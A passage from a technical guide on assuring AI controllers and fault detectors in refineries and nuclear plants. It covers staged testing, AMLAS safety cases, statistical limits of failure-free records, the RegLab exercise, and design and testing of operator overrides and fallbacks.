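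| Jebel Ali, Dubai | 14 gas turbines | 28.9 megawatts more capacity | Operator |

The figures may well be correct. A plant can measure its steam use quite accurately, and a false claim would be awkward for a supplier whose customers can check it. But the figures describe performance on ordinary days, while a safety assessment is mainly about faults and unusual conditions.

Saving energy can reduce safety. A column often uses the least energy when it runs close to a limit on purity, level or flooding, so an AI that saves steam may leave less time to respond when something goes wrong. Raising throughput can also reduce safety, because putting 2% more material through a column may leave its condenser and relief valves with less spare capacity.

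More stable control is some evidence of lower risk, because a process that stays near its targets should reach its alarms and trips less often. A plant should track demands on its trips and also record each time the guard blocks the AI or switches to the fallback. A rise in these blocks and switches would be a warning even if the product stayed within specification and the steam bill kept falling.

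## Testing the system and making the safety case

The plant has to test the AI's response to faults separately, because lower steam bills don't show how it will respond. Engineers run several kinds of test, since each has limits. Old records contain real plant data but can't change in response to the AI's decisions. A simulator can, though it may not behave exactly like the plant. Engineers start with tests in which a mistake can do no harm and end with tests in which the AI moves a real valve. They then write a safety case, which sets out what the results support and what remains in doubt.

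### Six tests, from old records to live control

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) advises testing a learned model again once engineers have connected it to the wider system. It mentions simulation, tests with real hardware, supervised trials and shadow running, in which the AI receives live data but nobody uses its output. The table below puts these tests in order for the AI that sets a column's reflux, and adds a replay of old data at the start. The criteria are examples, and a plant would derive its own from its hazard study.

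| Test | Start when | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | The model is fixed, and the testers have a year of records the developers never used | Every target is within the permitted range, and engineers can explain each large disagreement with the operators |
| Simulator with injected faults | The simulator reproduces several recorded upsets that nobody used to build it | The column stays safe in every case from the hazard study, including those where the AI fails and the guard takes over |
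| Hardware in the loop | The AI runs on the same computers and software versions as the plant will use | Every target arrives within its one-minute cycle, and the fallback takes over within three minutes of a crash or a cut cable |
| Shadow running | The live data have passed the input checks for a week | Three months have passed, including a change of feed, and engineers have corrected the cause of every target the guard would have blocked |
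| Trial with operator approval | Operators have trained with the AI and know they may refuse any target | In three months, operators have rejected no target as unsafe, and the column has responded as the simulator predicted |
| Limited closed loop | The limits, the trips and the return to manual control have worked in a test on the real column | The AI has run for 1,000 hours within narrow limits without causing a demand on a trip |

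If the developers change the model after a failed test, the new version should go back to the first test that the change could affect, which is usually the replay.

In a replay, testers feed old sensor records to the AI in their original order and compare its output with what happened. This suits a fault detector, which doesn't alter the process. Replay is a weaker test of the reflux AI, because if the operator set the reflux to 70 tonnes an hour and the AI would have set it to 80, the records show only how the column behaved at 70.

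The testers must also keep the training data out of the replay. Readings taken a minute apart are nearly identical, so if the developers trained the model on every other minute, the minutes in between are effectively training data too. Whole months or whole operating runs should go into either the training data or the replay. Hawkins and colleagues want people independent of the developers to verify the model, and they want a log that explains how this leakage was prevented.

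A simulator lets testers cause faults that nobody would risk in a real column. Each row of the hazard study becomes a group of runs in which the reflux target is too high, late, frozen or wrong for the operating mode. Testers should vary the size and speed of the fault and the feed rate at which it occurs. In some runs they should replace the AI's output with the worst target they can think of, because the guard must handle that too. If the AI trained on this simulator, it may have learned the simulator's mistakes, so a second simulator gives a harder test. Hawkins and colleagues warn that sensor noise and the changing friction of worn parts are very difficult to simulate.

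Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the plant's actual AI server, network and controllers to a simulated column. It can expose a target sent in the wrong unit, unsynchronized clocks or a calculation that takes too long when the server is busy. It adds little evidence about the real process because the column is still simulated.

Shadow running shows how the AI performs on live data, including missing readings, recalibrated instruments and feeds the developers never saw. Operators should not see the output at this stage, because if they acted on a warning, nobody could tell afterwards what would have happened without it. As in a replay, the AI's targets have no effect on the plant, and three months may pass without a serious fault.

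In the trial with operator approval, the AI begins to affect the process. Targets that operators refuse never reach the column, as at ENEOS Materials, so testers should run each refused target in the simulator to see what effect it would have had.

A limited closed loop might begin with the reflux kept between 65 and 75 tonnes an hour, in one operating mode and with an engineer present. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report on two proposed uses of AI in British nuclear facilities, recommends stricter controls while the AI's reliability is uncertain. The operator can later relax any that prove unnecessarily onerous. This stage shows how the AI and the column affect each other over weeks, but only within the limits set for it.

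### A detector that passed 27 tests and missed a leak

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission built a fault detector to learn what such tools can do. *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring* (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025) describes how the detector monitored the two pumps that circulate water through a boiling-water reactor. All the data came from a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant for operator training.

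The tool had a detector and a classifier. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then tries to rebuild them. The researchers trained it on about four hours of normal full-power operation, recorded every second, so it rebuilt normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. A large rebuilding error signalled a fault, which the classifier then identified. For the classifier, the researchers simulated six malfunctions: a runaway, an upper seal failure and a lower seal failure in each pump. They ran each malfunction at 500 severities, from 0.1% to 50%, and used 80% of the runs for training.

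The researchers first set the alarm threshold at the largest error seen in normal operation, but ordinary variation still triggered the alarm, so they doubled the threshold. They then tested the detector and classifier together in 27 one-hour runs. The detector detected every fault, on average 7.4 seconds after it began, though the slowest 5% of detections took more than about 42 seconds. The classifier identified every fault correctly.

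Villarreal and colleagues next tried a seventh fault, a leak in a heat exchanger tube. The detector could not distinguish the leak from normal operation. When they trained a new classifier on all seven faults, the leak also interfered with its learning of the original six. They believe the chosen signals did not capture the leak's effects. They had selected seven signals from the 46 that the simulator recorded in normal operation, mainly by expert judgement and with the pumps' own faults in mind.

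The 27 successes came from conditions close to the training data. Every run started from the same full-power state, every fault appeared suddenly, and every severity was one the researchers had also simulated for the classifier. Villarreal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test slow faults, reduced power or data from a real plant. The study is valuable mainly because they then tried a fault outside the original plan and published the failure, whereas a supplier could have stopped after the first 27 runs and reported a perfect score.

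### Conditions absent from the training data

A refinery can have years of sensor data but few examples of the events that matter most, such as start-ups and accidents. A column that runs for four years between shutdowns records more than two million minutes of operation but perhaps only one start-up. Accidents are even rarer, and safeguards cut most of them short. If a trip shuts off the steam when the column reaches 20.5 barg, the records contain no data on how the column behaves at 22 barg.

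ONR describes the same problem in weld inspection, where good manufacturing leaves few defects for an AI to learn from. It suggests considering at the start whether data from other applications or synthetic data would be suitable. For a column, engineers can simulate start-ups and cooling failures, or alter records from the live plant, for example by holding one pressure reading constant for an hour. Altered records keep the real noise of the other sensors but omit the control system's response to the false reading, so they are realistic only for the first moments of a fault.

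Testers can also withhold a condition they have data on, such as one crude oil, one season or one type of fault. They remove every record of that condition, train the model on the rest, and then test it on the removed records, repeating this for each condition in turn. The AI passes if it gives the right answer or flags the condition as unfamiliar. The worrying result is a confident wrong answer, because the operator has no reason to doubt it.

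To give that signal, the system needs a separate check on its inputs. Hawkins and colleagues recommend comparing them statistically with the training data. The simplest version flags any reading outside the range seen in training, but it misses ordinary values in an unusual combination. Suppose a column usually condenses 100 tonnes of vapour an hour, with a standard deviation of 10, and returns 70 as reflux, with a standard deviation of 8. The two normally rise and fall together, with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9. For two measurements, the $T^2$ statistic used in fault detectors is

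$$T^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

where each $z$ is the number of standard deviations from the usual value.

| Vapour (t/h) | Reflux (t/h) | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $T^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 78 | +1 | +1 | 1.1 |
| 90 | 78 | −1 | +1 | 20 |

If both measurements follow a bell curve, only 1% of normal readings score above about 9.2. The second combination scores well above that, although neither reading is unusual alone. At this threshold the check would still flag 1% of normal readings, so it needs the same kind of persistence rule as an alarm.

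A model's own confidence scores can't be relied on to reveal a condition it has no label for. The classifier in the pump study had no label for normal operation, so it would name a malfunction even when none existed. Its scores always added up to 100% across the faults it knew, so it would also have given an unknown fault one of those names. To deal with healthy readings, the researchers ran the classifier only after the detector had found something abnormal.

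When the check finds unfamiliar conditions, an advisory AI should stop naming causes, alert the operator that it is outside its tested range, and show which measurements triggered the check. A closed-loop AI should hand control to the fallback while it still has time to act. Testers need to measure how many of the withheld conditions the check catches and how often it interrupts normal operation. As the tube leak shows, even a good check will miss a developing fault if none of the AI's inputs respond to it.

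### What a run without failures proves

The rule that limits the accident rate to about $3/n$ after $n$ plant-years without an accident also applies to tests of a safeguard. If its PFD is $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest PFD that a clean record leaves reasonably open:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

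To support a PFD below 0.01, the upper limit for SIL 2, a system must handle about 300 demands without a failure. If it fails once in $n$ demands, the upper bound on its PFD rises to about $4.7/n$, so the test needs about 470 demands. With two failures, it needs about 630.

The same reasoning works for a controller that runs continuously, with hours in place of demands.

| Record without a failure | 95% upper bound | What the bound still allows |
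|---|---|---|
| 27 faults, as in the pump study | 0.1 per demand | One missed fault in ten |
| 300 demands | 0.01 per demand | One in 100 |
| 3,000 demands | 0.001 per demand | One in 1,000 |
| 840 hours, as in the 35-day trial at ENEOS Materials | 0.0036 an hour | A failure every 12 days |
| Four years of continuous running | 0.00009 an hour | A failure every 16 months |
| 34 years of continuous running | 0.00001 an hour | A failure every 11 years |

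Even if ENEOS Materials' AI had run continuously for four years without a dangerous failure, that record would not support a dangerous failure rate of 0.00001 an hour, the limit that IEC 61511 sets for an ordinary control system. The AI may fail dangerously far less often than once every 16 months, but four years is too short to show it.

Real demands are even harder to collect. If a column loses its cooling once every ten years, observing 300 losses would take 3,000 years, so nearly all the tests have to come from a simulator. The bound then holds for the simulated faults and applies to the plant only as far as the simulator is accurate.

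Inspectors in other fields use the same arithmetic. The weld-inspection AI that ONR discusses is meant to find 90% of significant defects with 95% confidence, the industry's current standard. To show this, it would need to find all of 29 test defects, or 45 out of 46. As the project describes them, the training and test sets contain no images of sound welds, so these tests could not measure how often the AI rejects a good one. The pump study also has little data on false alarms. Its 27 runs included about 8.5 hours of normal operation before the faults began. Even if there were no false alarms in that time, the upper bound on their rate would be about one every three hours.

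*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) lists *proven in use* as one of the common safety arguments, along with conformance to standards, field tests, simulation and formal proof. Arguing that a system is proven in use means inferring from its good record that it will stay reliable. The calculation behind this inference relies on assumptions that AI can easily violate.

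Test hours predict later performance only if the failure rate stays constant. A model that does well in spring may do badly in the first hot week of summer, so 840 hours of testing in mild weather are weak evidence of how it will perform in August. For tests on demand, the mix of faults has to match the plant's. If one in seven real faults were a tube leak and the pump detector missed them all, it would miss at least 14% of faults even if it caught every seal failure.

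The model and its conditions must also stay the same. A retrained model is a new one, so its count of hours starts again unless engineers can show that the change could not affect the result. Adelard considers assuring a model that keeps learning in service probably infeasible in most cases, because the plant would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe. Moving the model to another unit changes the conditions. The U.S. Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* reports that the supplier Blue Wave tested tools that improve sensor measurements in the reactor core at two nuclear stations. It projects that all 32 US boiling-water reactors could have them within three years. Results from the two stations would help the others, but each reactor has its own sensors and history, and ONR expects a fresh assessment whenever an AI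 moves to a new application.

Finally, the bound holds only if staff notice and record every failure. If an operator corrects a bad target without reporting it, or the guard blocks one without logging it, the record shows fewer failures than occurred. If staff notice only half of the failures, the true bound is twice as high.

### AMLAS, a method for arguing the safety of machine learning

Along with test results, a safety case needs an argument that the tests covered the right hazards and that the tested model is the one in the plant. AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a published method for building that argument as the model is developed. The table applies the method's six stages to a detector that warns of lost cooling in a distillation column.

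| AMLAS stage | Work on the column's fault detector |
|---|---|
| Safety scoping | Decide what the detector must do, given the alarms, trips and operators around it |
| Safety requirements | Turn "warn in time" into something testable, such as an alert within two minutes at any feed rate from 60 to 110 tonnes an hour |
| Data management | Collect records for each feed rate and season, and justify any gaps |
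| Model learning | Build the model and record why the developers chose it |
| Verification | Have independent testers check it against each requirement, using unseen data |
| Deployment | Test it with the real system and monitor the assumptions behind it |

Each stage ends with part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. If a later stage exposes a problem, the team may have to return to an earlier one. For example, if the detector is slow only at low feed rates, the training data may lack records from those conditions, in which case more training on the same records won't help.

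The second stage may be the most useful in a control room, because suppliers often quote an overall accuracy, such as 95%, that isn't tied to any specific hazard. In the Malaysian column, an alert within two minutes of the cooling failure would give the operator about seven minutes instead of two before the relief valves open. That extra time is a reason to require an alert within two minutes.

AMLAS also accepts mathematical proof as evidence, such as a proof that small changes in the inputs never change the model's answer. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a proof is useful only if the size of those changes is meaningful in practice. A proof that covers errors of up to 0.001 bar would not help with a column whose pressure transmitter can drift by 0.2 bar.

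The replay corresponds to the verification stage of AMLAS, and the later tests belong to its deployment stage. But AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and takes the plant's safety requirements and acceptable risk as given. The hazard study therefore has to come first, because a team could otherwise follow every stage and still build a detector for the wrong hazard.

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, such as a fault classifier. It is harder to apply to a reinforcement-learning controller, which has no list of correct answers to test against. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to such controllers, but its example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision.

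Complete examples of AMLAS in use come mostly from vehicles. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a system that brakes for pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the AMLAS process produces. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) works through an object detector for self-driving cars and discusses uses of AMLAS in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace. A refinery that adopts AMLAS would therefore have to work out much of the detail for itself. Producing all 34 pieces of evidence may also be excessive for a tool that only searches manuals.

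### A short safety case for a fault detector

The example below is for a detector that monitors one distillation column for lost cooling and faulty pressure readings. The detector shows alerts to the operator but cannot change the process. All the test results are invented. The main claim is that adding the detector does not make an accident more likely in normal operation at feed rates from 60 to 110 tonnes an hour.

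| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The existing protection works without the detector | The detector cannot write to the DCS, and the alarms and trips keep their own settings | Network inspection; every alarm and trip worked with the detector disconnected | Operators may start to wait for the detector before they respond to an alarm |
| It warns of lost cooling within two minutes | It did so across the permitted feed rates and for fast and slow failures | All 300 simulated failures and all three in the plant's records | The simulator may be wrong, and three real failures are too few to check it |
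| It rarely gives false alerts | Live data contain the noise and disturbances that operators will face | Two false alerts in 90 days of shadow running | The trial included no winter |
| It signals when conditions are unfamiliar | Testers withheld conditions from training and then presented them | It flagged or correctly diagnosed 37 of 40 | The three it missed were small leaks that no input measured |
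| Staff will know if it stops | A counter and a check on the age of the data trigger a message | The message appeared in all 20 tests with a stopped program or a cut cable | A stuck sensor can still send readings that look fresh |

The main claim is modest enough to support. The plant takes no credit for the detector in its risk calculation, so the 300 simulated failures are needed only to show that the warning is useful, not to establish a probability of failure on demand (PFD). A claim that the detector could replace the high-high alarm would need much stronger evidence than this table contains.

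Even the modest claim has a serious weakness in its first row. The disconnection test shows that the alarms still work, but operators who come to rely on the detector may respond to those alarms more slowly, and only tests with operators can show whether they do.

Two false alerts in 90 days is an average of one every 45 days, but the 95% upper bound on the rate is about one every 14 days. The plant could accept that upper rate for a single detector but reject it for each of fifty.

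If a safety case lists no doubts, probably nobody looked for any. Each doubt should lead to an action or a stated decision to accept the risk. The plant could extend the shadow trial through the winter, keep the field rounds that look for small leaks, and have the DCS hide the detector's advice during start-up, since the claim excludes start-up. The plant should also name the person who checks that these actions are carried out.

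### What the RegLab exercise concluded

Nuclear regulators have rehearsed this kind of argument with operators and suppliers in RegLab, a project of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). Participants examine a new technology together before anyone applies to use it. The NEA's *International RegLab Project* lists four planned exercises between March 2025 and August 2027. The first dealt with a hypothetical AI that monitors live data from many sensors in a nuclear plant for departures from normal behaviour.

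About 30 people met in Toronto on 23 and 24 October 2025 to work through a hypothetical use of AI in a nuclear plant. According to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*, the AI was meant to detect faults early, manage changes in risk, schedule maintenance and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits. The last purpose is the most demanding, since a wrong output could then use up the plant's safety margin.

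Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants developed a mock case covering safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards (the controls that keep nuclear material out of weapons), and examined it over two workshops. They saw potential for AI to provide earlier detection and better safety margins, but found that justifying it technically is still difficult.

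OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises the project's main finding that explainability, the ability of an AI to show people why it reached a result, helps to justify safety but is not enough alone where the safety implications are high. For example, a detector that relies on a stuck transmitter can give a clear and accurate account of how it reached the wrong answer.

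For high-stakes decisions, the participants therefore wanted several different barriers against mistakes. They suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physical model, which for the column could be a material balance. They proposed tight limits to keep an AI within the conditions it was trained on, and independent checks on the data. According to Nuclear News, they also suggested basing expectations of AI on the industry's long experience with human decisions.

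RegLab's findings are expert judgements about an imaginary system. Nobody ran the AI or measured its errors, and the project does not mean that regulators endorse any product. Still, the participants had different interests, and their conclusion agrees with separate research for the British regulator, ONR. ONR reports that researchers have so far found no suitable way to assure AI where failure would have significant consequences. The same research found that AI can work successfully in many nuclear applications when plants combine it with conventional technology.

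The RegLab report recommends that working groups write guidance on verifying AI, on the practical limits on its use and on managing the remaining risk with other safeguards. ONR expects that, in the near term, each application will probably need its own framework of evidence, proportionate to the AI's role and its contribution to risk. A plant should therefore agree the tests and their pass marks with its regulator, or with an independent assessor, before it sees the results.

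## Giving operators an override that works

Operators will sometimes need to overrule even a well-tested AI. Their override must work even when the AI's server or network has failed, and they need enough time to use it. "Override" can mean any of four actions, from ignoring a suggestion to shutting down the plant, and each needs its own equipment.

### Four kinds of override

| Override | Signal path | What the AI must not share |
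|---|---|---|
| Reject advice | The operator declines or ignores a suggestion, and nothing reaches the DCS | The readings and alarms that the operator uses to judge the advice |
| Switch one loop to its fallback or to manual | The operator changes the loop's mode on the DCS screen, and the DCS controller stops using the AI's target | The mode switch, its display, the fallback's logic and, where possible, its sensor |
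| Stop all AI functions | A button wired to the DCS makes every controller refuse the AI's commands and start its fallback | The button, its wiring, and the logic and network that carry out the stop |
| Trip the plant | A button wired to the shutdown valves cuts the power that holds them in their running position, and springs move them | Everything, including the instruments that confirm the shutdown |

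If an operator does not respond to the AI's advice, the system must treat the advice as rejected. A product that applied a suggestion after a countdown unless the operator objected would be closed-loop AI with a veto, and the plant should assess it as such. The operator also needs evidence that has not passed through the AI. *CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025), a control-room review method published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, asks whether at least one display shows the system's status from inputs the AI has not filtered. Without such a display, an AI that ranks alarms or fills in missing readings could hide a measurement that contradicts its advice.

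For a single control loop, the switch that turns off the AI should be in the distributed control system (DCS). An "off" button on the AI's own screen is a poor design because it only sends the AI server a request to stop. If the program has hung, the request has no effect and the DCS keeps using the last target it received. If a level transmitter is stuck, the fallback controller may be relying on it too, so the operator must also be able to select a second transmitter or set the valve by hand.

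Stopping every AI function can have side effects. CISA and its partners recommend keeping a list of AI components and anything that relies on them. For example, an AI might estimate product purity between laboratory samples and pass the estimate to an ordinary controller. Stopping the AI would leave that controller without a measurement, though nobody had thought of the controller as part of the AI. The stop should also clear old advice from the screens so that nobody acts on it later.

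The manual trip is for cases where the other overrides have failed or would take too long. Each valve needs a position switch so that the operator can see it has closed. The light at Three Mile Island showed only the closing signal. The trip should also work in one direction only. Johnsen and colleagues say that operators should not normally override the actions of safety systems, so a button that stops the AI must never cancel a trip or switch on a bypass.

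### Switching without a jump

A fallback that has been idle for weeks may start with an output very different from the AI's. Suppose the fallback for the reflux is an ordinary level controller, which sets the reflux $R$ in tonnes an hour from the drum's level $L$ in percent:

$$R = 2\,(L-50) + I$$

The term $I$ is the controller's accumulated correction, the integral part of PID control. The AI has set the reflux to 84 tonnes an hour and the level is 44%. If $I$ is still 70 from the last time the fallback ran, the new reflux is $2 \times (-6) + 70 = 58$. The reflux drops by 26 tonnes an hour at the switch, which would spoil the top product and upset the column.

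Leaving the fallback running in the background does not solve this. Its output has no effect, so the level error persists, and $I$ keeps growing or shrinking until it reaches a limit. Engineers call this windup. Instead, the DCS should keep recalculating $I$ so that the fallback's output always matches the AI's:

$$I = R_{\text{AI}} - 2\,(L-50) = 84 + 12 = 96$$

The fallback then starts at exactly 84 and lowers the reflux gradually while the level stays below 50%. This is called bumpless transfer. If the fallback follows a set point that the AI had been choosing, the DCS has to copy that set point too, or the loop will move toward a target from weeks ago.

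Bumpless transfer initially prolongs the problem when the AI's last output is the cause, such as a flow of 84 tonnes an hour that is emptying the drum. Manual mode does the same, because the valve stays where the AI left it until somebody moves it. The DCS therefore needs a gentle transfer for planned work such as maintenance, and a separate protective transfer. The protective transfer should start from the present value and move towards a safe one as fast as the column can tolerate, such as the 5 tonnes an hour each minute used earlier for the reflux.

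### Keeping the fallback ready

The DCS can check that the fallback has some of what it needs: a valid measurement, a valve that responds to commands, an output that tracks the AI's, and a set point suited to the current operating mode. The console should show the result. If the fallback is not ready, the AI should not be in control. Engineers also have to retune the fallback after they change the plant, even if the AI has been running the loop and nobody has noticed that the old settings no longer suit the loop.

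CISA and its partners advise plants to set performance and safety limits for the AI's output and return to non-AI control when it falls below them. They also recommend adding procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI to the plant's existing safety and incident plans. Operators can then follow a familiar procedure.

Manual mode is a realistic fallback only if operators can keep up with the work. The two valves at ENEOS Materials needed attention about every 15 minutes before the AI took over. If each adjustment takes two minutes, two valves need four minutes of work in every 15, which one operator can manage alongside other duties. At the same rate, the 13 valves that the AI adjusts on the crude unit at Kawasaki would need 26 minutes of work in every 15. A unit like that needs conventional controllers as its fallback, or enough staff on every shift to run it by hand.

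### Stopping halfway through a change

Stopping an AI can be dangerous even if it has done nothing wrong. Suppose an AI is raising a column's throughput. It first increases the reflux to 90 tonnes an hour, then adds heat to raise the flow of condensing vapour from 80 to 100 tonnes an hour. For a few minutes the drum loses 10 tonnes an hour, which the five tonnes it holds can cover.

Ten minutes into the change, before the extra heat has taken effect, an operator presses stop. If the DCS holds the last targets and cancels the extra heat, the reflux stays at 90 tonnes an hour while only 80 condense. The drum has 3.3 tonnes left and runs dry in 20 minutes. The AI had chosen each target correctly, but the combination was safe only as a step towards another.

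Cutting everything to zero is no better, since a column's heat has to be reduced gradually. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what "stop" means at each stage of a manoeuvre. For the reflux, the level fallback can take over at any stage, provided it has time to act. For a change with no stable halfway point, such as moving a hot stream from one vessel to another, fixed logic in the DCS should either finish the change or reverse it.

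The safest arrangement is to divide long manoeuvres into steps, each ending in a state the fallback can hold. The AI may begin the next step only when the DCS confirms that the column has reached that state. This slows the manoeuvre but limits how many situations engineers must analyse and test.

### What the law and the standards require

Few of the binding texts mention AI, and several apply only to safety systems. The table summarizes each requirement, so a plant should check the exact wording in the edition that applies to it.

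| Text | Requirement | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the AI must be able to understand its limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, remain aware of the risk of over-reliance, and decide not to use it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | High-risk AI, in normal control or in safety systems |
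| 10 CFR 50.54(i) | Apart from stated exceptions, only a licensed operator or senior operator may manipulate the reactor's controls | US reactors licensed under the older rules, including in normal control |
| IEC 61511 | The plant must have a manual means, independent of the safety system's logic, of operating its final elements, such as shutdown valves, unless the safety requirements specification directs otherwise | Safety instrumented systems only |
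| IEEE 603 | The control room must have a manual means of starting each automatic protective action in each division (a redundant set of safety equipment), with few operator steps and a minimum of equipment | Reactor safety systems only |
| NRC Branch Technical Position 7-19 | The main control room should have displays and manual controls for critical safety functions that are independent of the digital safety system and different enough not to share its faults | Digital reactor safety systems; guidance for NRC reviewers |

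Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to describing an AI override, but most refinery AI probably falls outside the Act's high-risk rules. The article requires an override only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It sets no response time and does not require the stop to be independent of the AI's computer, so a button on the AI's own screen might comply even though it would not work if the program hung.

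IEC 61511 is stricter about independence and requires that a fault in the safety system's logic not disable the manual shutdown. But it does not require the ordinary control system to have a switch between an AI and its fallback, so the plant has to write that requirement itself. Otherwise, a refinery could meet the standard in full and still have an AI that operators could stop only by tripping the column.

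For nuclear stations, the scope of the licensing rule depends on the definition of "controls". The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, defines controls as apparatus whose manipulation directly affects a reactor's reactivity (the balance of the chain reaction) or power level. This includes a control rod drive but not a cooling-water pump for an office building. The eCFR also defines an operator as an individual licensed to manipulate a control, so an AI cannot be the operator.

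Conventional automatic controllers already move control rods in some reactors, as part of a design that the NRC has reviewed. An AI would presumably need the same kind of approval before it could do so, and the licence holder would have to explain how a licensed person remains in charge.

A separate rule covers equipment that affects the reactor less directly. Under the older regulations, 10 CFR 50.54(j) allows staff to use such equipment only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. The counterpart in Part 53, also in the eCFR, requires a qualified person to be monitoring plant conditions at the time. An AI that adjusted the feedwater heaters every minute could affect reactivity by changing the temperature of the water entering the reactor. A monitoring requirement is easier to apply to such frequent automatic changes than a consent requirement, though neither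 rule was written with a learned controller in mind.

The two texts on reactor safety systems are useful models for other plants, though neither fully addresses AI. IEEE 603 calls for few steps and little equipment because every extra screen or computer can fail. Branch Technical Position 7-19 covers displays as well as controls because operators need to see when to act. Dennis lists guidance on fail-safe design in safety systems among the recommendations that the NRC's working group was still considering in September 2025.

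### Whether the operator has enough time

An override that works may still be used too late. Suppose 65 tonnes of vapour condense each hour and the AI wrongly holds the reflux at its upper limit of 90 tonnes an hour. The product flow is already zero, so the drum loses 25 tonnes an hour and the five tonnes in it last 12 minutes. Those 12 minutes are the process safety time, after which the pump runs dry unless its trip works.

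The error becomes visible after 4 minutes, when the level has fallen by a third. The operator takes 3 minutes to notice it among other duties, 5 to work out the cause and 2 to switch the loop to its fallback:

$$4 + 3 + 5 + 2 = 14 \text{ minutes}$$

The switch comes two minutes after the drum is empty, so the plant cannot count manual takeover as a safeguard. In the earlier risk calculation, this would raise the operator's probability of failure on demand from 0.1 to 1 and make the accident rate ten times higher.

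Even a switch at 11 minutes would be too late. The fallback lowers the reflux rate by 5 tonnes an hour every minute, so it needs five minutes to remove the excess of 25 tonnes an hour, and the drum loses about another tonne in that time. The operator must therefore complete the switch within 9.5 minutes of the error. The table shows whether some possible improvements would meet this limit.

| Change | Visible | Notice | Diagnose | Act | Total | Latest useful switch |
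|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 14 | 9.5 |
| Switch with one button | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 13 | 9.5 |
| Switch first, diagnose afterwards | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Alarm when the reflux exceeds the condensing vapour | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Lower the reflux limit from 90 to 77.5 tonnes an hour | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 18 | 22.7 |
| The button, the alarm and "switch first" together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9.5 |

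The one-button switch saves only a minute because most of the delay comes before the operator acts. The alarm saves five minutes because it compares two flows instead of waiting for the level to fall. It can use the vapour estimate based on the cooling water's temperature.

Lowering the reflux limit halves the excess, so the drum takes twice as long to empty. The error also takes longer to notice because the level falls more slowly, but this delay is much shorter than the time the operator gains. However, the AI can no longer use the highest reflux, even when the column needs it.

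The alarm alone leaves half a minute to spare, which is too little because these are typical times and some operators will take longer. If takeovers averaged nine minutes with a standard deviation of two, about 40% would miss the limit. The plant should compare the limit with the slower takeover times, and even then claim a PFD no lower than 0.1 for the operator.

A one-minute diagnosis is possible only if the procedure already specifies what to do. Johnsen and colleagues say the pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, after losing power in both engines, took two minutes to decide what to do. They regard that as an exceptional minimum for decisions under such pressure. A control room should not rely on average operators deciding faster during an alarm flood. For the reflux, the instruction could be: "If this alarm sounds, switch to the fallback, then find out why." That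 works only if switching is nearly always safe, which is another reason to keep the fallback ready.

If no combination of changes gives operators enough time to override an error, an automatic guard or trip has to stop it. The plant should still provide the manual override for slower errors, but should give it no credit for the fast ones.

### An acceptance test for the override

The test should show that the override works in the conditions where operators would need it. Switching the AI off while the plant is steady and the AI is running normally proves very little. The pass marks below are examples for the reflux AI.

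| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Leave a suggestion unanswered for an hour, then reject it | No target in the DCS changes |
| Switch the loop at steady load | The reflux moves by less than 1 tonne an hour in the first minute, and the screen shows the new mode within two seconds |
| Repeat with the AI program frozen, its network cable unplugged and its server sending constant commands | The switch works each time, and the DCS accepts no command from the AI afterwards |
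| Repeat with the drum's level transmitter stuck | The operator can choose the second transmitter or control the valve by hand |
| On the simulator, stop all AI functions at ten points in a change of throughput | The drum keeps at least one tonne, and no trip has to act |
| Restart the AI server and the DCS | The AI stays off until an operator approves its return |
| During a planned shutdown, press the trip button with the AI and the operator screens off | The valves close within their required time, and their own position switches confirm it |
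| On the simulator, give crews an AI error at a time they do not expect | The fallback has control within 9.5 minutes in all 29 runs |

Only the last test measures the whole time budget. As with the weld-inspection AI, 29 successes without a failure are enough to support a failure rate of at most one in ten, and one late takeover would raise the number of runs needed to 46. The runs should use different crews, including night staff and newer operators, because running one good crew 29 times would mostly show how quickly that crew learned the test. The simulator should also produce the other alarms that would sound at the same time.

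Security measures need testing too. Johnsen and colleagues ask whether strict authentication could delay an operator's response in an emergency. If the console locks after ten minutes and the operator needs a card and a password to reopen it, the test should start with a locked console. Safeguards against accidental use also need testing. Johnsen and colleagues suggest requiring confirmation for critical commands such as shutdowns, and covering or recessing the controls. A confirmation box depends on a working screen, so a hinged cover is the better choice for the hardwired trip button.

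### Using CRIOP to review the override

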